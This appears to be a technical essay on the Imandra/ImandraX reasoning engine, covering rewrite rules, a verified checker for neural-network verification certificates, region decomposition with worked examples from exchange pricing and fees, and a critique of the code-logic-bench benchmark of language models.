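Imandra's proofs rely mostly on rewrite rules, which need to be written with care. Imandra's *Simplification* stresses that a rule works in one direction only, so the right side should be the simpler one. A rule such as x + y = y + x has no simpler side and would make the simplifier loop. The annotation `[@@permutative]` prevents this by allowing the swap only when the result comes earlier in a fixed ordering. A rule with conditions fires only if the simplifier can reduce every condition to true, and failure to do so is a common reason that a rule seems to do nothing.

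The engine also has to find values for all of a rule's variables. One example is the lemma that if x is in y and y is a subset of z, then x is in z. The engine rejects it as a rewrite rule because the pattern "x is in z" does not contain y. The user has to mark the subset condition as the place to look for y.

Passmore and colleagues hope that, with a good set of rules, simplification alone will prove most useful theorems in a subject. Building that set is the main skill a user has to learn.

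Imandra's documentation lists some forty tactics, which are commands for individual proof steps. `[%use ...]` adds a particular instance of an earlier theorem to the hypotheses, `[%cases ...]` splits the proof into cases on conditions the user names, `[%expand ...]` expands one definition, and `[%subgoal ...]` assumes a statement that must be proved separately. The operator `@>` chains tactics, and many scripts end with `auto`.

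### A verified checker for neural-network proofs

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues applied these methods to a much larger problem in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Marabou is a program that decides whether a neural network can produce a forbidden output from a given range of inputs. If it can, Marabou supplies an input that anyone can run through the network to check. A "no" answer requires the user to trust a large program that calculates in floating point, so Marabou can write a certificate for each one. An earlier checker for these certificates was unverified C++ code.

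The paper's small example has two inputs between 0 and 1 and an output y = 2f₂ − f₁, where f₁ and f₂ are the outputs of two hidden neurons and are never negative. Can y lie between 4 and 5? Each hidden neuron turns negative values into 0 and passes other values through, so Marabou splits on the second neuron. In the first case f₂ = 0, and the certificate tells the checker to add up four quantities:

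- 2f₂ − f₁ − y, which is 0
- −f₂ taken twice, which is at least 0 because f₂ ≤ 0 in this case
- f₁, which is at least 0
- y − 4, which is at least 0 if y is in the forbidden range

The sum cannot be negative, but all the variables cancel and leave −4, so no input produces a forbidden output in this case. In the second case, f₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 2, and another list of multipliers gives a contradiction. This method rests on Farkas's lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities. A solver is needed to find the multipliers, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

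Desmartin and colleagues wrote a checker in IML and proved that whenever it accepts a certificate, the forbidden output is impossible. The proof uses an induction scheme that Imandra derived from the checker's recursion. For an unsplit case, the result follows from Farkas's lemma. For a split, they had to show that any solution of the whole problem also solves one of the halves.

The automation needed a lot of help. The script for the main theorem cites three lemmas by name and switches off seven definitions. The part for Farkas's lemma alone is nearly 200 lines long. The team stated the lemma in terms of polynomials instead of the usual matrices because Imandra handles polynomials more easily. It was also awkward to link definitions that pick out the i-th element of a list with definitions that recurse through the list.

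The team then ran the checker on 456 certificates from two small networks, and it accepted all of them. These are the average times in seconds:

| Task | Neurons | Certificates | Marabou solves | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 137 | 276 | 5.40 | 0.003 | 24.64 |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 | 0.03 | 26.72 |

Desmartin and colleagues describe this as a slowdown of 4.5 to 5 times, comparing Imandra's checking time with Marabou's solving time. The Imandra checker is roughly 8,000 times slower than the C++ checker on the first task and 900 times slower on the second. They attribute this mainly to exact arithmetic and to using lists where faster data structures exist.

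They also left out certificates of 5 MB or more and turned off a shortcut that Marabou needs for larger networks. The checker has code for the shortcut, but the soundness proof does not cover it. The proof also does not cover the translation of a network and its safety requirement into the query that Marabou receives.

### What "proved" depends on

ImandraX checks lemmas in parallel, so a "proved" result is conditional until the earlier lemmas have also passed. Each lemma may assume only those before it, which prevents circular reasoning. The result to rely on is that of `imandrax-cli check`, which checks every theorem in a file and which Imandra recommends for automated builds.

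Even then, the user has to trust that the rewriting into first-order form, the simplifier, the waterfall and the SMT solver are all free of errors that affect the result. In the 2020 design, a server did all the reasoning, usually in the cloud. ImandraX lets the user choose an SMT solver or leave the choice to the engine.

Marabou's certificates address the same problem, but ImandraX's documentation describes no counterpart for its own proofs. A program that calls the engine receives a proof as printed text. For Farkas's lemma, this text restates the goal, reports that simplification reduces it to true, and names six rules. A person can follow the argument from this, but a machine could not check it without redoing the search. The engine has internal proof objects, since one of its tactics combines them, but the documentation gives no way to export them and mentions no independent checker.

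### Proofs written by language models

The proof assistant Lean separates finding a proof from checking it. Whether a person or a program writes the proof, Lean turns it into a complete record of its logical steps, which a small program called the kernel checks. Lean's reference manual describes a stricter procedure for proofs from untrusted authors. A tool builds the proof in a sandbox, exports the record, replays it outside the sandbox with the kernel or a separate checker, and confirms that the theorem is the one the user asked for.

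This suits language models, which can make a mistake at any step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote a Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days in 2026. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and took about six billion output tokens. It is too long for anyone to review by hand, but Lean checked it, and it uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A fixed sequence of heuristics like the waterfall could not have planned such a proof.

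In 2026, a team at Aarhus University that included Akhil Arora and Bas Spitters tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on CLEVER, a set of program-verification problems in Lean. Claude Code proved programs correct against sound specifications for 87.5% of the problems. It also wrote its own specifications. The team considers 98.8% of them arguably valid, but the benchmark's automatic test accepted 81.3%, counting only problems without errors in the benchmark. Lean's kernel can't settle this disagreement because it checks whether a proof establishes a statement, not whether the statement is the right specification.

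The waterfall is the better first choice for routine properties of a program. It proves the double reversal from a one-word instruction, and the user doesn't have to pay for a language model. When a goal is false, the engine often returns a counterexample, while a language model that fails to find a proof may leave the user unsure whether one exists. The waterfall's main weaknesses are that the user has to think of the missing lemmas and can't check the result independently of the engine.

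A language model can help with the first of these. Lin and colleagues already use one with ImandraX to write models and goals, and it could propose lemmas in the same way. ImandraX would try to prove or refute each lemma, so a bad one would only waste time, as long as the user doesn't count the theorem as proved until ImandraX has proved the lemma.

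## Dividing a function's inputs into regions

In region decomposition, Imandra divides all of a function's possible inputs into finitely many regions, and on each region a single expression gives the result. The user only has to supply the function, whereas unrolling and induction start from a verification goal, which requires the user to know which property to check.

Lin and colleagues use a small discount function as an example. Standard customers get a discount of 10 on orders above 100 and nothing on other orders, while premium customers get 20 on orders above 100 and 10 on other orders. ImandraX divides the inputs into four regions. In one, the constraints are that the customer is not premium and the amount is at least 101, the result is 10, and the sample input is a standard customer's order of 101. A region's result can also be a formula such as x + 89, so one region may cover many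 different outputs.

### What the list guarantees

The user requests a decomposition by adding `[@@decomp top ()]` to a definition. According to Imandra's current reference, the resulting list of regions is equivalent to the function when read as a chain of conditionals, which returns the first region's result if that region's constraints hold, otherwise tries the second region, and so on. The regions cover every input and "typically" do not overlap.

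If the user adds a side condition, which is a true-or-false function, the regions cover only the inputs for which it holds. Regions can overlap when the user merges one decomposition into another, so a count of regions may include some inputs twice.

### From branches to regions

The idea comes from cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which George Collins devised in the 1970s for systems of polynomial inequalities. The method divides space into finitely many cells on which no polynomial in the system changes sign, so checking one point in a cell is enough to determine whether the inequalities hold throughout it.

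The company's documents give only an outline of how this works for programs, and the 2020 system description by Passmore and colleagues leaves it out. Imandra lists the ingredients as symbolic execution, automated induction and decision procedures for nonlinear arithmetic. Symbolic execution means running a program on an unknown x instead of a number. In outline, the engine:

1. follows every branch that x could take
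2. collects the conditions along each path
3. simplifies the conditions and the result, using the user's lemmas if there are any
4. discards regions whose conditions contradict each other

ImandraX fully attempts the last step only if the user requests it with `prune`. Without pruning, the list may contain regions that no input can reach.

Imandra's introductory guide has an example with two functions on integers. The first, `g`, returns 9 when x is above 22 and 100 + x otherwise. The second, `f`, goes down this list and uses the first condition that holds:

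| Condition | Result of `f` |
|---|---|
| x > 99 | 100 |
| 23 < x < 70 | x + 89 |
| x > 20 | g(x) + 20 |
| x > −2 | 103 |
| none of these | 99 |

The first two branches give one region each. Evaluation gets past them when x is at most 99 and lies outside the range 24 to 69. A region's constraints must all hold together, so "outside the range" has to become two cases, x ≤ 23 and x ≥ 70. Each case has four possible endings: two through `g`, then 103 and 99. That makes ten candidate regions. Three of them are impossible, because they need x to be at least 70 and also at most 22. These seven remain:

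| Inputs | Result |
|---|---|
| x ≥ 100 | 100 |
| 70 to 99 | 29 |
| 24 to 69 | x + 89 |
| 23 | 29 |
| 21 and 22 | x + 120 |
| −1 to 20 | 103 |
| x ≤ −2 | 99 |

*Describing Algorithms* (Ignatovich, 2019) reports that Imandra also finds seven regions. Only six of the results are distinct, since 29 appears twice. ImandraX's combine operator, `~|`, joins regions with the same result, so it would leave six regions here. The joined region would have the constraint "x is 23 or between 70 and 99".

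The table makes the input 23 look suspicious, because the function returns 142 for 22, 29 for 23 and 113 for 24. Perhaps the programmer meant `x > 22` in both functions. A random test between −1000 and 1000 has a 1 in 2,001 chance of hitting 23, but the list of regions always includes it.

Ignatovich writes that Imandra internally proves that the regions together are equivalent to the original function. Users can check this by writing the table as a chain of conditions and asking the engine to verify that the chain equals `f x` for every x.

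### Restricting the inputs with a side condition

With the side condition x > 23, three regions of `f` remain: 24 to 69, 70 to 99, and 100 upwards. (The guide's printed output shows two regions with nothing in them, but the definitions clearly leave three.)

A side condition can also restrict the output, because it can call the function itself. With the side condition `f x = 29`, the engine would return the regions 23 and 70 to 99. This is useful for studying failures, because a decomposition restricted to a bad outcome lists every kind of input that leads to it, while a counterexample is only one such input.

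### Leaving functions unopened with a basis

Large models call many small functions, and each adds its own branches. The user can put some of these functions in the basis, and the engine then treats them as single symbols. The guide's example is a function, `dt_less_than`, that compares two dates. It returns true if the first date has the smaller year and false if it has the larger one. If the years are equal, it compares the months in the same way, and so on down to the seconds. If all six fields are equal, it returns true. Each field adds two paths and the final case adds one, for a total of 13. A second function, `is_more_important`, returns true if one transaction is worth more than twice as much as another and otherwise compares their dates, so it has 14 paths. (The guide gives 12 regions for the comparison, and both 13 and 14 for the function that calls it.) With the comparison in the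 basis, `is_more_important` has only two regions. In the first, the value is more than twice as large and the result is true. In the second, it is not, and the result is `dt_less_than t1.date t2.date`.

The list of two regions is easier to read, but it shows only the function's misleading name, `dt_less_than`, and so hides a mistake that is visible in the list of 13. In the last of those 13 regions, all six fields are equal and the result is true, so the function means "less than or equal to". Two transactions with the same date and the same positive value are therefore each more important than the other, which could cause problems for a program that sorts them. It is safer to decompose a function by itself once before putting it in a basis. The merge operator, `<<`, can put the details back later.

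### Why the number of regions is not a fixed property

The programmer could have packed each date into one number, such as 20260131093000 for 9:30 on 31 January 2026, and compared the two numbers. For valid dates, this gives the same answers with one comparison instead of 13 paths.

The number of regions also depends on how the engine treats true-or-false results. Ignatovich's example function, `myfunc`, checks whether a number `a` is above 10 and, if not, whether it is above 5. It returns true if either check succeeds and false otherwise. The function has three paths, but the 2019 engine returned a single region with no constraints and the result `a > 5`. If ImandraX did the same with the date comparison, that function would also have one region, with a long formula as its result. Two region counts are therefore comparable only if the way the function is written, the basis, and the engine's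 version and settings all match, since each can change the count.

### Forty-four ways to price a trade

Imandra's *Region Decomposition* models part of the rulebook of SIX, the Swiss stock exchange, as a function. The function takes the waiting buy and sell orders and a reference price (usually the last stable trading price) and returns the price of the next trade. Imandra's *CodeLogician Tutorial* reports 44 regions for this function, and counting its paths by hand also gives 44.

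In one region, the best buy order and the best sell order are both market orders of the same size. Neither has a price, so the exchange looks at the second order on each side. If both of these have prices, with the buy price at or below the reference price and the sell price below the reference price, the trade happens at the second sell order's price. If the sell price is instead at or above the reference price, a neighbouring region applies and the trade happens at the reference price.

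The 44 regions have only six different results. The price is unknown, equal to the reference price, or equal to the price of the first or second order on either side. Combining regions with the same result would therefore let a reader answer a question such as "when does the reference price apply?" from one long entry.

The model also seems to contain a mistake. When a quote meets a limit order, the price depends on whether the quote arrived second. For a buy quote, the model correctly checks that the buy order is the later one. For a sell quote, it makes the same check, when it should check that the sell order is later. Suppose a sell quote at 10.00 is waiting and a larger buy order with a limit of 10.05 arrives. According to the comments in the code, the price should be that of the existing quote, 10.00, but the model returns 10.05. The decomposition reproduces this behavior because it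 describes the model as written. To find the mistake, a person has to compare the regions for buy and sell quotes and notice that they are not mirror images.

### Generating tests from regions

Each region's sample input and result together form a test case. For the discount function, Lin and colleagues' open-source tool `imandrax-codegen` writes four Python tests. One checks that a standard order of 0 gets no discount, and another checks that a standard order of 101 gets a discount of 10.

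One test per region can still miss errors at the boundaries. If the production code gives standard customers the discount from 100 instead of from 101, it passes both tests but is wrong for an order of exactly 100. In cylindrical algebraic decomposition, one point can represent a whole cell because the signs of the polynomials cannot change within it. One test may not represent a whole region, because the production code may change its behaviour at different points from the model. Testing both sides of each boundary, here 100 and 101, would catch this error. The constraints give the boundaries, and the engine can generate as many samples per region as the user wants.

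The expected test results come from the formal model. If a language model translated that formal model from the code under test, the translation usually reproduces any bug in the code, so the buggy output becomes the expected result and the test passes. Such tests are good at catching mistranslations and accidental changes in later versions. To find errors that were in the code from the start, someone has to read the regions or write a verification goal.

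Regions can also be used to measure how much of a function's behavior an existing test suite covers. Ignatovich explains that Imandra can turn each region into a function that checks whether an input belongs to that region. A suite that tests `f` on 0, 50 and 150 covers three of seven regions, or three of six once regions are combined. The percentage covered helps find gaps, but it depends on how the engine draws the regions.

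### When there are too many regions

A function that makes 20 independent yes-or-no tests in a row has 2²⁰ paths, about a million. Simplification helps when several paths lead to the same formula, as in `myfunc`, but often they don't. The user then needs a side condition or a larger basis.

Recursive functions are harder to divide, because a function that goes through a list has a separate path for every length. Imandra Core had a limit on the number of rounds of expansion and three settings for expanding recursive calls, which Imandra's *Module type Modular_decomp_intf.S* lists as never, explicit and speculative. If the engine never expands the calls, `List.length` presumably has two regions. The empty list gives 0, and every other list gives 1 plus the length of the tail. These regions cover all inputs but don't separate non-empty lists by length.

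For state machines, which process one message after another, Imandra's *Iterative Decomposition Framework* decomposes a fixed number of steps. In its example, the state is a number that starts at 0, and each message adds to it, subtracts from it or resets it. The user asks for two steps, first any message and then an addition. In one region, both messages are additions, the first amount is between 51 and 9,000 but not 1,337, the second is positive, and their sum, which becomes the final state, is at most 9,000. The engine also supplies sample messages, adding 51 and then 1, and replays them to show the state going from 0 to 51 to 52.

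The step function in this example has nine paths, so five steps have up to 9⁵ = 59,049 combinations before the engine removes the impossible ones. Aesthetic Integration's *Problem of tests generation for event-driven algorithms*, published under the company's former name, warns that this exponential growth quickly makes the task infeasible unless the user adds constraints. One such constraint is to fix the message type at each step, as the example does for its second step.

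### A stock exchange's fees

Lin and colleagues also decomposed a model of the London Stock Exchange's price list. The exchange charges a rate in basis points (hundredths of a percent) of a trade's value, with a minimum charge. It adds 0.25 basis points for hidden orders, which other traders cannot see. Some firms that supply orders to the market have a negative rate, so the exchange pays them, and the minimum does not apply to them.

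The function for this fee has six regions. There are three situations (a negative rate, a fee below the minimum, and a fee at or above it), and each occurs with and without the extra charge for hidden orders.

The boundary between the second and third situations is where the rate times the trade's value equals the minimum. At the standard rate of 0.45 basis points and a minimum of £0.11, the boundary is £2,444.44, and a trader pays the minimum on any trade below that. On another plan, with 0.15 basis points and a minimum of £0.05, it is £3,333.33. The price list does not directly state these figures, which would be useful to a firm that makes many small trades.

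Lin and colleagues miscalculate the effective rate in their example of a £1,000 trade. The calculated fee is £0.045, so the trader pays the minimum of £0.11. They give the effective rate as 11 basis points, 24 times the stated rate, but it is 1.1 basis points, about 2.4 times the stated rate. The error does not affect the regions.

They also proved two goals about the fees. An order that must trade immediately or be cancelled costs exactly £0.01 more than the same order left open for the day, and a visible order with a zero rate and a zero minimum has a zero fee. The second goal uses IML's exact real numbers, so its proof doesn't cover floating-point arithmetic, although they say it rules out accidental charges from floating-point errors.

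### Can language models find the regions themselves?

In January 2026 Lin and colleagues published a benchmark called code-logic-bench to test this. It has 50 Python programs based on real systems, such as a reactor safety system and the handshake that opens a secure internet connection, with three questions about each. Five language models answered from the source code alone. Four other models judged the answers on seven metrics, and the team averaged their scores:

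| Metric | What it measures | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| State space estimation | number of regions | 0.186 |
| Coverage completeness | share of the regions found | 0.490 |
| Edge case detection | share of unusual cases found | 0.597 |
| Outcome precision | exact conditions instead of vague ones | 0.613 |
| Direction accuracy | correct conclusion | 0.635 |
| Decision boundary clarity | share of the constraints found | 0.695 |
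| Control flow understanding | order and structure of the branches | 0.746 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall score, 0.601, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.589. Lin and colleagues report that CodeLogician closes a gap of 41 to 47 percentage points. However, CodeLogician's score of 1.0 is guaranteed, because its own answers are the answer key. The key may contain errors, since CodeLogician uses a language model to translate the Python code into IML. Imandra's *code-logic-bench* repository includes the prompts that produced CodeLogician's answers.

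The lowest score, for counting regions, is the least informative. One question asks how many "distinct routing scenarios" a transport program has for sea routes under geopolitical tensions. The answer key gives 117, the number of regions, while the five models answered 3, 14, 15, 15 and 60. But the question does not define a scenario as a region. Counting only the three levels of tension gives 3. Multiplying by the five kinds of weather gives 15, and then by the four kinds of cargo gives 60. The program also has numerical thresholds, such as a cargo value of 100,000, which bring the count to 117. All of these are reasonable ways to count, and the key's number could change if the programmer rewrote the code.

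The scoring formula adds to the problem. If d is the difference between the answer and the key, the score is 1 / (1 + log₂(d + 1)). An answer of 60 gets 0.146 and an answer of 3 gets 0.127, although the first is wrong by a factor of 2 and the second by a factor of 39. An answer of 116, which is off by only one, would get 0.5.

Questions with a definite answer are more informative. All five models correctly found the two situations in which the transport program rejects ordinary air cargo. Another question was whether valuable and urgent cargo on an approved air route always triggers emergency routing. It does, because emergency routing requires three of four conditions and this cargo always meets three: it is valuable, it is urgent, and its route time is under 72 hours, since the maximum for air is 24. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro got this right, Grok Code Fast 1 got it wrong, and Claude Opus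 4.5 first answered no and then corrected itself.

In the benchmark, these language models worked only from the source code and missed many of the cases that region decomposition lists. The benchmark cannot measure how much more accurate CodeLogician is, because it has no independent answer key. Besides adding one, a better test would tell the models what counts as a region and let them run the code, as coding agents routinely do.

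By May 2026, Imandra's ranking *Logical reasoning for AI coding agents* had added one newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 64.9%. It lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 61.7%, slightly higher than in the paper, and CodeLogician still at 100%. There seem to be no published scores for the stronger models released since then.
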